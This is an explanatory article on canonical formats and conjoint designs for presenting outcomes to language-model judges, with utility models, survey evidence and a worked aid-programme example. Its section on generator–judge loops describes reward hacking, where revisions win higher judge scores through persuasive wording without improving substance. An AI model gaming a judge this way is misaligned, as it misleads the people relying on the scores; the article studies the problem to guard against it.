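# Fixed formats for describing outcomes to language-model judges

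## Why the wording of an outcome matters to a model that judges it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Researchers also use them as evaluators. They show a model a description of a possible outcome and ask how good it would be, or show it two and ask which it would prefer. One reason is to find out what a model values, since training may leave it with preferences that no developer chose. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed looking for such preferences by collecting many of these answers and testing whether they are consistent with one another.

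In these studies, an outcome is a possible state of the world or course of events, and the judge is the language model that evaluates it. Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The judge reads only a line or two of text about each outcome. Two people will rarely describe the same event in the same words, so the judge's answer may depend on the event, the wording, or both. Some researchers therefore write every outcome in a study in one fixed format.

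### Ratings, choices and utility scores

A researcher can put an outcome to a judge in two ways. In the first, a rating, the judge sees one outcome and returns a number, say from 0 to 10. Rating a hundred outcomes takes only a hundred questions, but the judge has no fixed definition of a 7, so the number may mean different things from one question to the next. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids ratings on the grounds that, without an outside scoring guide, they are often poorly calibrated and inconsistent with one another.

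In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two outcomes and names the one it prefers, so it needs no scale. This can take many questions, because each answer covers only two outcomes and 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the number by choosing, in each round, pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and had been in few comparisons so far. Their prompt presents two options as observations about the state of the world, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allows only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever option comes first. The result is the proportion of trials in which the judge chose one outcome over the other, such as 15 of 20.

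A random utility model turns these proportions into scores. It supposes that each outcome has a utility, that some noise disturbs the utility every time the judge answers, and that the judge picks whichever outcome comes out higher on that occasion. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this type in 1927. It treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², and gives the probability that the judge prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* as

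$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here *s* is the combined noise of the two outcomes, and Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. The further apart the two means are relative to the noise, the more reliably the model picks the outcome with the higher mean. An outcome that the model judges inconsistently gets a large σ.

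The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, has one number θ for each outcome and no separate noise term:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{e^{\theta_x}+e^{\theta_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_x-\theta_y)}}$$

According to *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models belong to the same statistical family but differ in the curve that links utilities to probabilities, which is normal in Thurstone's model and logistic in Bradley–Terry. If the judge chose *x* over *y* in 15 of 20 trials, Bradley–Terry puts their utilities ln 3, or about 1.1, apart, while Thurstone's model, with both variances set to 1, puts them about 0.95 apart. With many outcomes, a computer searches for the set of utilities that makes the observed choices most probable.

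Both formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction, so a utility of 1.1 is meaningless without the other outcomes' scores. Using these scores also doesn't require any view about what happens inside the model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" to mean that a model behaves as if it had an ordering of the options. They also question whether one ordering is enough. A judge may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in their alternative model the judge draws one of several orderings for each answer and follows it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities first and then tests behaviour to address a separate question, whether a high utility carries over into what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

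### The generator–judge loop

A judge's scores can also guide the writing of text. In a generator–judge loop, one call to a language model writes candidates and another scores or compares them. The program keeps the highest-rated candidates, asks for revisions, and repeats the process. Engineers use such loops when no formula or test can measure quality. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) describes the lack of such a measure as the main limit on earlier methods of automated search.

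The simplest version keeps one text at a time. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), the generator receives the current best text and all the criticism so far, then writes a new version. The judge compares the two and returns a preference and a written comment. If the new version wins, it replaces the old one. The comment joins the earlier criticism whichever version wins. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or after several rounds in a row without improvement.

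Karlekar and colleagues keep a growing pool of candidates and use the same language model to generate and judge them. Each round begins by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons so far, which gives every candidate an estimated utility and a margin of error. The program then draws a plausible value for each candidate from within its margin and sends the candidates with the highest values to the judge in pairs, so that few comparisons go to candidates with almost no chance of being the best. Finally, it picks strong candidates as parents, shows them to the generator with their estimated scores, and adds the offspring to the pool. The candidates in the study were answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code, where a researcher can check at the end whether the winner is correct.

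Descriptions of outcomes have no such check. Suppose the task is to describe the best thing a health programme could achieve in a poor district. The generator can raise the score by changing the facts, so that the programme treats more people or its benefit lasts longer, or by describing the same facts more movingly. Nothing in the loop separates these two kinds of gain, because each step passes on only a text and its score. Even if the generator does not aim to persuade, selection will keep warmer prose if the revisions vary in tone as well as substance and the judge scores warmer prose even slightly higher.

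Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a process that optimises a proxy for quality raises the proxy without raising the quality. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) hypothesised that a language model revising essays under another model's scores would earn ever higher scores while the essays did not improve or got worse. This can happen without changing either model's parameters. It requires only a judge that imperfectly approximates the reader's preferences and repeated selection on that judge's scores.

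The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes a search of almost exactly this kind. Its researchers used reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, to produce the text a model would most prefer in a hypothetical comparison. The only training signal was the judge's forced choices. One of the resulting texts is a string of phrases about sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. It describes a pleasant scene in evocative language, and nobody can tell from the text alone how much each contributed to its success.

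Such a loop need not end in empty rhetoric. If the judge responds strongly to facts and only weakly to tone, the best-scoring text will mostly describe a good outcome in appealing language. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the wording effect and on how strongly the loop selects for high scores.

### What a description states and how it states it

The content of a description is the facts it states about the outcome. Its presentation is everything else, including word choice, order, length, emphasis and tone. A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from changing the presentation but not the content.

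The example that runs through the following sections is a health or aid programme in a poor district. Four things about it can vary. It helps 1,000 people or 10,000. The benefit is sight-restoring surgery or a cash grant. The benefit lasts 5 years or 30. And either each recipient agreed to take part, or recipients were not asked. Here is one version of the programme in flat prose:

> A programme in a poor district gives 1,000 people sight-restoring surgery. The benefit lasts 30 years. Each recipient agreed to take part.

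And here is the same version as an advertiser might write it:

> A truly visionary programme brings the priceless gift of sight-restoring surgery to a poor district. Not ten people, not a hundred, but a full 1,000 receive it, and the benefit lasts for 30 extraordinary years. Best of all, each and every recipient agreed to take part!

Both texts give the same number of people, benefit, duration and consent. The second is longer and adds praise ("visionary", "priceless") and a build-up before the number. A judge that responds only to the four facts should be indifferent between the texts. If it counts helping more people as better, it should prefer the first text once the number there is raised to 10,000.

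Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, formalised this separation for research proposals. They treat a proposal as a pair ⟨*S*, *T*⟩ of substance and presentation, rewrite it as ⟨*S*, *T*′⟩ with only the presentation changed, and take the difference between the judge's two scores. If the judge scores only substance, the difference stays near zero for any *T*′. Their rewrites include wordier, more visionary and more confident versions, others that stress novelty or practical use, and a plain version without rhetoric. They also include a neutral paraphrase as a control, since any rewriting may move a score a little. They also require the judge to respond to substance, because a judge that gives every text the same score is insensitive to style but useless. In the programme example, the judge must score the flat and promotional texts about the same and still change its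 score when 1,000 becomes 10,000.

It is less obvious where content ends and wording begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in the reviewing of scientific papers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, and they grant that clarity and exposition are proper grounds for a reviewer's judgment. Clear writing makes a paper better, but the description of an outcome is not part of the outcome. A better paragraph about the eyesight of 1,000 people does not improve their eyesight. The case against letting wording affect the judgment is therefore stronger for outcomes than for papers.

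However, a judge may infer facts from a description's tone that the text does not state. It might take the promotional text's enthusiasm as a sign that the programme is well run, or its salesmanship as a sign that something is wrong. Both inferences are reasonable, since tone does carry information in ordinary life. Two descriptions can therefore match in every stated fact and still leave a reader with different beliefs about the outcome. Whether the judge learns something from the tone or is merely swayed by it, a researcher will have trouble telling how much weight the judge gives to the four facts.

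More data of the same kind will not solve it. In the simplest case, the utility that a Bradley–Terry fit assigns to a description is a sum,

$$\theta = v(\text{facts}) + w(\text{wording})$$

and the judge's choices reveal only the total. If each outcome in the study appears in a single wording, then a thousand further comparisons will pin down θ more precisely and leave the split between *v* and *w* as unknown as before. The choices may be perfectly consistent with one another too, because a judge with a steady taste for warm prose is a consistent judge.

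Since only differences in θ matter, a wording term that is the same for every outcome cancels when the judge compares two of them, leaving the difference in *v*. The cancellation is exact only if the shared wording adds the same amount to every outcome, whatever the facts.

### The canonical format

A canonical format is one fixed way of writing every outcome in a study, so that descriptions differ only in the facts they state. Researchers use three main forms.

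A sentence template is fixed wording with slots for the facts. When Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities of different goods, each outcome amounted to "N units of X", with one slot for the number and one for the good. A template for the programme might be "A programme in a poor district gives [number] people [benefit]. The benefit lasts [years] years. [Consent statement]." Filling in these slots gives the flat text above.

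An attribute list does away with the sentences and sets out the features one below another, each with its value:

> People helped: 1,000
> Benefit: sight-restoring surgery
> Years the benefit lasts: 30
> Consent: each recipient agreed

Each feature on which outcomes differ is an attribute, and each value it can take is a level.

A factorial design adds a plan for which combinations the judge will see. The researcher fixes the attributes and their levels in advance and varies the attributes independently, usually at random, while a template or a list supplies the wording. Four attributes with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or profiles. Because the number of people helped, the kind of benefit, its duration and consent vary separately, the researcher can estimate how each affects the judge's choices. A handful of outcomes picked by hand would seldom allow this.

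The flat text and the promotional text become the same description in any of the three forms. Someone has to do the conversion, however, and it is simple here only because both texts state all four facts. If the advertiser had not mentioned consent, that slot would have been empty, and the researcher would have had to find out the answer or allow "not stated" as a separate level.

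## How templates and attribute lists are written

To build a canonical format, a researcher chooses the attributes, then the levels of each attribute, the phrases that express them, a rule for missing facts, and finally the length and order. Most of the practical knowledge about these steps comes from surveys that ask people to judge such descriptions. Sociologists call these factorial surveys and each description a vignette, while market researchers and political scientists usually call the method conjoint analysis.

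### Choosing the attributes

An attribute belongs in the format if the outcomes differ on it and a judge might reasonably care about the difference. For the aid programme, cost would be a sensible fifth attribute. If the description omits cost, a judge may assume that treating 10,000 people costs ten times as much as treating 1,000, and its answers about the number of people will then include that guess.

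Attributes can also overlap. Suppose the researcher adds "total years of restored sight". This equals the number of people multiplied by the duration, so 1,000 people and 30 years make 30,000. A computer that varies all three at random will soon produce impossible outcomes, such as 1,000 people, 30 years and a total of 300,000. A less obvious overlap is between "consent" and "respect for recipients' wishes". A judge given both may count one fact twice, or may try to work out how staff respected wishes they never asked about.

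An attribute should also be a fact rather than a verdict. A researcher who writes "Quality of the programme: high" has already made the evaluation that the judge is supposed to make.

Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, calls the choice of attributes a theoretical act because it commits the researcher to claiming that the attributes capture the relevant differences between outcomes, that they are independent of one another, and that their levels cover a suitable range. The paper presents survey software that can use a language model to suggest attributes from a study's title and description. Brauner considers these suggestions fit only for brainstorming or teaching unless an expert reviews them, because the model may omit an attribute that matters in the field or merge two that tend to go together.

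A study with human respondents can include only a limited number of attributes. In *First equals most important?*, Auspurg and Jäckle (2012) cite earlier experiments in which people coped well with about eight attributes per vignette but judged less consistently with twelve, especially if they had less education. Brauner's software allows at most six attributes, with two to four levels each. Fatigue does not build up over a long questionnaire when a language model gets each question in a new conversation, so a researcher could perhaps give it longer descriptions.

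The number of combinations still grows quickly. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) asked students about the fairness of imaginary employees' pay and described each employee by eight attributes with two to ten levels each. This made 48,000 possible vignettes, of which the study used 240.

### Levels and units

A level should leave the judge as little as possible to guess. "1,000 people" is better than "many people" because the judge doesn't have to choose a number. Sauer and colleagues gave earnings in euros, from 500 to 15,000, but said only whether each employee had little or much experience. Readers may well imagine more years of experience for a 60-year-old employee than for a 30-year-old. If so, some of the apparent effect of age is due to the experience that readers inferred from it.

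Units should stay the same across outcomes. If one programme lasts "30 years" and another "half a decade", the wording changes along with the duration. Amounts of money need particular care, because "$300 each" and "$300,000 for the district" can describe the same payment to 1,000 people, and the larger figure may make a stronger impression.

The range of levels also matters. A study with 1,000 and 10,000 people can only show how much that tenfold increase affects the judge's answers. The researcher needs a third level to find out whether a further increase to 100,000 would have as large an effect. Even if the number of people had a large effect, that would not show that it matters more than duration in general, because the two durations differ only by a factor of six.

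Some levels make sense separately but not in combination. Sauer and colleagues removed illogical or very implausible employees, such as doctors without a university degree. The programme has a similar problem, since it is hard to see how a single cash grant could last 30 years. The researcher could drop that combination, but benefit and duration would then no longer vary independently, because every cash grant would last 5 years while some surgery would last 30. Sauer and colleagues limited this problem by selecting vignettes in which the attributes were as uncorrelated as possible and each level appeared about equally often. For the programme, it is simpler to redefine the level as "a yearly cash grant of $300" and duration as the number of years people receive it, which makes all 16 combinations possible.

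Possible combinations of attributes may still be strange. Giving people money without asking them is slightly high-handed, while operating on their eyes without asking is an assault, yet both outcomes have the same level of the consent attribute. The researcher can keep both, but a single figure for the importance of consent will then be an average over two very different wrongs.

### Labels, missing facts and length

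The labels "People helped" and "Benefit" both imply that the outcome is good. This does little harm if every outcome in the study is a benefit, but "People reached" and "What each person receives" are safer if some programmes have no effect or make people worse off. The wording of levels can also imply a judgment. "Consent: respected" and "Consent: violated" include the researcher's own moral assessment, and the judge's rating may partly reflect the word "violated". It is better to state what happened, as in "Staff asked recipients, who agreed" or "Staff did not ask recipients".

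Every description leaves something out. Mazeika and colleagues used the outcome "AIs gain the legal right to own property", which does not specify a country, a date or any limits on the right. A judge's answer may depend on what it assumes about each. An omission is a bigger problem when the missing fact is one of the study's attributes, because the judge's assumption about it may change with the other attributes. If the consent line is blank, a judge might assume that surgery patients consented and cash recipients did not. Surgery would then score higher partly because of that assumption.

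The remedy depends on why the fact is missing. If it is the same for every outcome, the researcher can state it once at the start, as Sauer and colleagues did when they told respondents that all the employees worked 40 hours a week. If it varies but the researcher's source omits it, the line can read "the source does not say whether staff asked recipients". This is clumsier than "not recorded", but it does not suggest that the programme kept poor records. "Nobody knows" means something different from both, and suits facts about the future better than facts about consent. An explicit "not stated" level also helps the researcher check what the judge assumes when a fact is missing. If programmes with that level score about as well as programmes whose recipients agreed, the judge is probably assuming agreement.

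Phrases for the levels of one attribute should be about the same length, because a longer phrase may attract more attention or make its outcome look better documented. "Each recipient agreed to take part" has six words, and its natural opposite, "recipients were not asked whether they wished to take part", has ten. "Staff asked recipients, who agreed" and "staff did not ask recipients" have five words each. Often the lengths can't be made exactly equal, and padding can do more harm than a small difference. Adding "in a modern clinic" to "sight-restoring surgery" makes it as long as "a yearly cash grant of $300", but also adds a fact about the clinic.

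### Setting the order

The researcher also has to choose the order of the attributes. Auspurg and Jäckle studied how much order affects human judges in a web survey of 300 students, who judged the pay of imaginary employees. The order sometimes changed the conclusion about which characteristics should determine pay. This happened only in complex tasks, with twelve attributes instead of eight, or two questions about each vignette instead of one. Students who knew little about the topic or had weak attitudes to it were more susceptible, but cognitive ability made no apparent difference.

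Auspurg and Jäckle discuss several possible causes. People may remember the start of a list better than the middle. Early items may affect how people interpret later ones, and some people may stop paying attention once they have read enough to give an acceptable answer.

With only four attributes, this finding is reassuring about human readers, though language models may react to order differently. The researcher can guard against order effects by randomly drawing one of the 24 possible orders for each comparison, so that the same attribute doesn't always come first. Both options in a comparison should use the same order so the judge can compare them line by line.

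Full randomisation is sometimes awkward. "Years it lasts" makes no sense until the reader knows what lasts, so that line should stay directly below the benefit, which leaves six possible orders. Cassel, Magnusson and Lundmark (2022) had a similar problem with descriptions of workers in *The Impact of Presentation Format on Conjoint Designs*, so they put the facts about the worker in one block and the facts about other people's pay in another, and randomised only which block came first.

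### The same programme in four forms

A sentence template with a number slot suits studies that vary little besides quantity. "[Number] people in a poor district receive sight-restoring surgery" is easy to fill without mistakes, but it leaves duration and consent to the judge's imagination. With all four attributes, the sentence becomes:

> In a poor district, 1,000 people receive sight-restoring surgery with results that last 30 years, and staff asked recipients, who agreed.

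This is still readable, but the consent clause is awkward at the end, and "results that last 30 years" does not suit a yearly cash grant. Each further slot adds similar problems. The attributes are also hard to reorder because the sentence has to stay grammatical.

A list of labelled attributes avoids the grammar altogether:

> Place: a poor district
> People reached: 1,000
> What each person receives: sight-restoring surgery
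> Years it lasts: 30
> Consent: staff asked recipients, who agreed

The researcher can reorder the lines and will notice at once if one is blank. However, the labels make the study's purpose more obvious. A judge can easily infer from a line that begins with "Consent" that the researcher is interested in consent. Sauer and colleagues raise the same concern about tables for human respondents. When the attributes stand out, people may be more inclined to give the answer that looks socially desirable, whereas in a story the researcher can mention a sensitive matter in passing.

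A table has one column for each option. Here the programme appears beside a different version of itself:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Place | a poor district | a poor district |
| People reached | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| What each person receives | sight-restoring surgery | a yearly cash grant of $300 |
| Years it lasts | 30 | 5 |
| Consent | staff asked recipients, who agreed | staff did not ask recipients |

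A table with a row for each attribute and a column for each option makes the differences easy to see. It also makes it easy to pick the option that is better on more rows without considering how much each difference matters. A human reader can look down a column, but a language model usually receives the table as a single run of text with separators between the entries, so it has to work out which entries belong to which option.

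In a slotted narrative, most of the text is fixed and only certain phrases vary. They are in bold here, though the judge would see them in ordinary type:

> In March a programme opened an office beside the market in a poor district. By the end of the year, **1,000 people** had received **sight-restoring surgery**. **Staff asked the recipients, and they agreed.** The benefit lasts **30 years**.

Running text is the closest form to how people hear about events in ordinary life, which Sauer and colleagues consider its main attraction. They also warn that readers may overlook an attribute. The fixed sentences add facts that the researcher does not want to study, here an office, a market and a month, and they have to suit all 16 combinations. "Surgeons worked through the summer", for example, would make no sense in the cash version. Even a small stylistic improvement can change the content. If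 the last sentence became "Organisers expect the benefit to last 30 years", it would turn a fact into a forecast, and a judge could reasonably value the benefit less.

### Text and tables in surveys of people

Several studies have given people the same vignettes as text and as tables. Sauer and colleagues collected 7,895 ratings from 408 students at 27 German universities. About half the students read each employee's description as running text and half as a table. The format did not significantly change the effects of the eight attributes on the ratings, either individually or jointly. Students were not significantly faster with tables either.

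The form of the answer mattered much more. Some students used an eleven-point scale, while others expressed the degree of unfairness with any number they liked. The estimated effects of five of the eight attributes differed significantly between these groups. Students left 8.3% of vignettes unrated on the open scale and 2.9% on the eleven-point scale.

Students are used to complicated reading, so the result might not hold for everybody. Shamon, Dülmer and Giza (2022), in *The Factorial Survey*, ran an online experiment with a quota sample, whose mix of respondents follows set proportions. Tables led to fewer missing ratings than text overall, particularly among people with less education. They took no less time, and the answers were no less consistent. Sauer and colleagues point out that most of the missing ratings in that experiment came from people who refused the whole task or gave the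 same rating throughout. Among those who took part properly, text led to fewer missing ratings.

Cassel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger Swedish sample. In one part, 2,068 people read four descriptions of workers, either as text or in tables, and stated the salary that each worker deserved. Text did better at first, since a worker's effort influenced the salary more than it did in a table. By the fourth description, tables did better. The unexplained variance in the answers had doubled among people who read text, but had risen by only about a quarter among people who read tables.

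In the other part, people chose between two political parties, which is closer to the forced choices that researchers give language models. Tables did better than text on most measures. Of the people who read text, 27.6% refused, gave the same answer every time or quit partway through, compared with 19.9% of those who read tables. People who read text also took longer, averaging 255 seconds for four choices, compared with 223 seconds for those who read tables.

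Much of the advantage of tables therefore comes from keeping people interested and answering. A language model that receives each comparison in a new conversation sees no earlier vignettes, so these results are a weak reason to give it tables. The finding that students weighed the attributes similarly in both formats is more relevant. It suggests that format may not matter much for a short profile, although a study of 408 students could miss small differences and none of these experiments tested a language model.

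### GenerativeConjoint and the case against tables

Brauner's GenerativeConjoint (June 2026) is a free web application for conjoint surveys of people. It can present each profile as a table, a short text or an image.

Brauner mainly objects that tables may lead people to evaluate a profile piece by piece, when in ordinary life they would respond to it as a whole. Tables also present all attributes as if people could trade them against one another, which may be false of complicated social situations. Respondents may also look at one or two conspicuous rows and ignore the others. This last concern is hard to reconcile with the Swedish salary experiment, in which people reading text rather than tables responded less and less consistently to the attributes.

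To use the text mode, the researcher defines attributes and levels in the usual way and then writes a base prompt with instructions on content and style. For each profile, the software adds the levels to this prompt as a structured list and sends it to a language model, which typically returns three to five sentences. Respondents see the texts on cards and click on the one they prefer. The researcher can also attach a hint to any level, which the language model receives but respondents do not see. In Brauner's example, the hint for "High screen brightness" gives a figure of 1,000 nits, which is a plain fact, and adds that the screen is suitable for outdoor use in direct sunlight, which is close to advertising.

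For the aid programme, the base prompt might ask for four plain sentences that mention every attribute and nothing else. The language model could still write more warmly about restored sight than about cash, or soften the fact that staff did not ask recipients. GenerativeConjoint has no automatic check that a text matches its profile, so the researcher has to read the texts and regenerate any unsuitable ones.

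The software also stores only one text per profile and shows it to every respondent. Brauner acknowledges that an odd phrase will therefore affect all respondents in the same way. Adding respondents will not separate the effect of the phrase from that of the facts. Brauner proposes that a later version could generate several texts per profile and assign them at random. This would average out accidental differences in phrasing, but not a regular tendency to write more warmly about certain levels, because all the texts for those levels would share it.

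So far Brauner has reported a trial of the image mode only. Fifty-five people in the United Kingdom each made eight choices between drawings of care robots, which varied in style, size, means of movement and room. Size influenced their choices most, and they rated the images as clear and useful. Brauner presents the trial as a proof of concept. It cannot show whether richer descriptions lead to better answers, because nobody saw the same robots described in a table or a text. Images also make it harder to leave facts out, since a drawing has to give a robot a colour even if a text would not mention one.

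GenerativeConjoint lets advanced users have an attribute control the style of the text instead of appearing among the stated facts, which would be useful for studying wording. For example, tone (plain or promotional) could be a fifth attribute of the aid programme, making 32 descriptions instead of 16. Because tone would vary independently of the facts, the researcher could estimate its effect on the judge's choices in the same way as the effect of duration or consent.

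## How conjoint designs estimate the weight of each attribute

Suppose a judge prefers a programme that gave 10,000 people surgery with their agreement to one that gave 1,000 people cash without asking them. The reason may be the number of people, the benefit, the consent or all three, and asking the judge again will not show which. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, which changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Nobody could tell which of these had affected readers, or whether readers had inferred something else from them, such as the immigrant's education or religion. Statisticians call such effects aliased. A conjoint design separates them by varying each attribute independently.

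### Full, fractional and random designs

In a full factorial design, the judge sees every possible profile. Half of the aid programme's 16 profiles have consent and half do not, and both halves contain the same mix of numbers of people, benefits and durations. If the judge rates all 16, any difference between the two halves' average ratings comes from consent, apart from noise. The researcher can group the same ratings by duration, benefit or number of people, so every rating contributes to all four estimates. With pairwise choices, 16 profiles make 120 pairs, or 240 questions if each pair appears in both orders, and a language model can easily answer all of them many times.

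A fractional factorial design uses a selected part of the full set of profiles. For the aid programme, the researcher could keep the eight profiles in which none, two or all four of the attributes have the better level. Each level still appears in four profiles, and each combination of levels from any two attributes appears in two, so the researcher can still estimate the four effects separately.

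The drawback is that some interactions become aliased. Benefit and consent interact if, for example, consent matters more for surgery than for cash. In these eight profiles, though, benefit and consent are at matching levels (both better or both worse) exactly when number and duration are, so the researcher can't tell an interaction between benefit and consent from one between number and duration.

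Hainmueller and colleagues propose drawing the levels of each profile at random instead. In one of their experiments, 311 people judged imaginary presidential candidates with eight attributes. Six attributes, such as religion, profession and age, had six levels each, while gender and military service had two, so there were 186,624 possible candidates. The respondents rated only 3,466 profiles, so very few candidates can have appeared more than once. Each of the six ages, however, appeared nearly 600 times, combined with many different religions, professions and incomes. The other differences between age groups therefore cancel on average. In a small study, the older candidates might still happen to be richer, so it is worth checking whether the other attributes are balanced across ages.

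The levels for race and ethnicity included both "White" and "Caucasian", in case the two terms had different effects. This is the same idea as making tone an attribute of the aid programme.

Excluding impossible profiles makes some attributes vary together in a random design too. In another experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, every immigrant profile with a highly skilled job also had at least two years of college. The remedy is to compare two professions at each level of education where both occur, then average the differences.

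### Part-worths and choice probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives every outcome a utility of its own. An additive conjoint model calculates the utility from the outcome's attributes, so four numbers can replace sixteen:

$$V(x) = \sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Here *x*ₖ is 1 if the profile has the second level of attribute *k* and 0 if it has the first. The number βₖ is a part-worth, the amount of utility the second level adds. An attribute with three levels would need two part-worths, both relative to the first level.

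The logit formula for choices is the Bradley–Terry formula with *V*(A) − *V*(B) in place of the difference between the two values of θ.

The part-worths in this table are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Attribute | First level | Second level | Invented part-worth of the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.8 |
| What each person receives | a yearly cash grant of $300 | sight-restoring surgery | 0.5 |
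| Years it lasts | 5 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Consent | staff did not ask recipients | staff asked recipients, who agreed | 1.0 |

Suppose profile A gives 10,000 people a cash grant for 5 years, with consent. Its utility is 0.8 + 0 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.8. Profile B gives 1,000 people surgery with effects that last 30 years, also with consent. Its utility is 0 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.1. A's utility is 0.3 lower than B's, so the judge chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43. Consent has the largest part-worth but doesn't affect this choice, because both programmes have it.

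In a real study, the researcher estimates the part-worths from the judge's choices. Each comparison becomes a row of data containing the judge's choice and the differences between the two profiles. In the comparison of A with B, the differences are +1 for people, −1 for benefit, −1 for duration and 0 for consent. The researcher then fits the four part-worths in the same way as Bradley–Terry utilities.

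The additive formula assumes that each level adds the same amount of utility whatever the other levels are. Thirty years instead of five must add 0.6 for both surgery and cash, and for both 1,000 people and 10,000. The logistic curve also assumes that the noise in the judge's answers follows a particular distribution and is equally large for every profile. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, consider additivity the more important assumption, because other common curves give nearly the same results in practice. A researcher who suspects that consent matters more for surgery can add a fifth part-worth for surgery with consent.

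Part-worths also have no unit of their own. If the judge answered more randomly, all four would shrink together, even if the attributes' relative importance stayed the same. A part-worth for consent of 1.0 in one judge and 0.5 in another therefore does not show that the first gives consent twice as much weight.

### From part-worths to exchange rates

Ratios of part-worths avoid this problem. Such a ratio is an exchange rate, showing how much of one attribute makes up for a change in another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution.

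In the invented example, ten times as many people add 0.8 to the utility. If utility is linear in the logarithm of the number of people, then *m* times as many add 0.8 log₁₀ *m*. The longer duration adds 0.6, so the two are worth the same when

$$0.8\log_{10} m = 0.6, \qquad m = 10^{0.75} \approx 5.6$$

A benefit that lasts 30 years for 1,000 people is thus worth as much as one that lasts 5 years for about 5,600. The first totals 30,000 person-years and the second about 28,000, so this imaginary judge comes close to ranking benefits by person-years alone.

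The logarithm was an assumption, however. If every additional person were worth the same, 9,000 more people would add 0.8, so 6,750 more would add 0.6. Starting from 1,000 people, the longer duration would then be worth as much as multiplying the number of people by 7.75. Determining which curve is right would require testing a third level for the number of people.

The same calculation for consent gives 10^1.25, or about 18 times as many people. But the study only covers 1,000 to 10,000 people, so this figure assumes that the curve continues beyond 10,000.

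Calculating an exchange rate separately for each judge is also safer than calculating one from averages across judges. Suppose that a longer duration has a part-worth of 0.6 for two models, while ten times as many people has a part-worth of 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. The longer duration is then worth 5.6 times as many people to the first model and 1,000 times as many to the second. Averaging the part-worths first gives 0.6 and 0.5, and an exchange rate of about 16, which describes neither model.

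Another common summary is the share of the variation in utility that each attribute accounts for. With two equally frequent levels, this share is proportional to the square of the part-worth, so consent accounts for 44% in the example and the number of people for 28%. If the larger programme reached 100,000 people instead, the logarithmic curve would give this level a part-worth of 1.6. The number of people would then account for 61% and consent for 24%, although the judge would be the same. *Preference Measurement*, a text on marketing research, warns that results that change with the range the researchers chose reflect the design of the study. The exchange rate of 5.6 would stay the same, as long as the logarithmic curve was right.

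### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on an additive utility or a logistic curve. Their average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the mean change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes level and everything else stays the same.

To find the AMCE of reaching 10,000 people instead of 1,000, take a programme that reaches 1,000 and a particular rival, and note how likely the judge is to choose the programme. Then raise the number to 10,000, leave the rest of the programme and its rival unchanged, and note the change in probability. The programme has 8 possible combinations of the other three attributes and 16 possible rivals, which makes 128 such changes. The AMCE is their weighted average:

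$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{r,\,o} p(r,o)\,\big[P\big((10{,}000,r) \succ o\big) - P\big((1{,}000,r) \succ o\big)\big]$$

Here *r* is the rest of the programme, *o* is its rival and *p* is the weight of each combination.

The researcher does not have to observe all 128 changes. If the levels vary independently, the researcher can take the proportion of programmes reaching 10,000 people that the judge chose and subtract the same proportion for programmes reaching 1,000. With the invented part-worths and equally frequent levels, these proportions would be about 58% and 42%, so the AMCE would be 16 percentage points. The AMCEs of consent, the longer duration and surgery would be about 21, 12 and 10 points.

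Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, note that some researchers have mistaken the AMCE of being a female candidate for the probability that a woman beats a man. In the aid example, a programme that reaches 10,000 people beats one that reaches 1,000 about 66% of the time, averaging over their other attributes. The AMCE is smaller than the gap between the two programmes' win rates in these contests because half of a programme's rivals reach as many people as it does.

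The AMCE is a difference between averages, so researchers can estimate it without assuming how the judge decides. The judge could add up utilities, or look only at consent and use the other attributes just to break ties. Researchers do need to assign the levels at random and assume that earlier comparisons don't affect later ones and that an option's position doesn't affect the choice.

If the additive logit model is correct, it predicts the same AMCEs as the simple counts. Acharya and colleagues make this check in three published studies, and the two sets of estimates nearly match. For a single judge, though, this is a weak test of additivity, because fitting the part-worths already forces the predicted and observed averages close together. Comparing the prediction for each of the 120 pairs with the judge's actual choices is a stronger test.

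### Which profiles enter the average

The researcher chooses the weights *p*, and this choice can change the result. Suppose consent adds 1.6 to the utility of surgery but 0.4 to that of cash. Consent then adds 1.0 on average if surgery and cash are equally common, but 0.52 if nine programmes in ten give cash.

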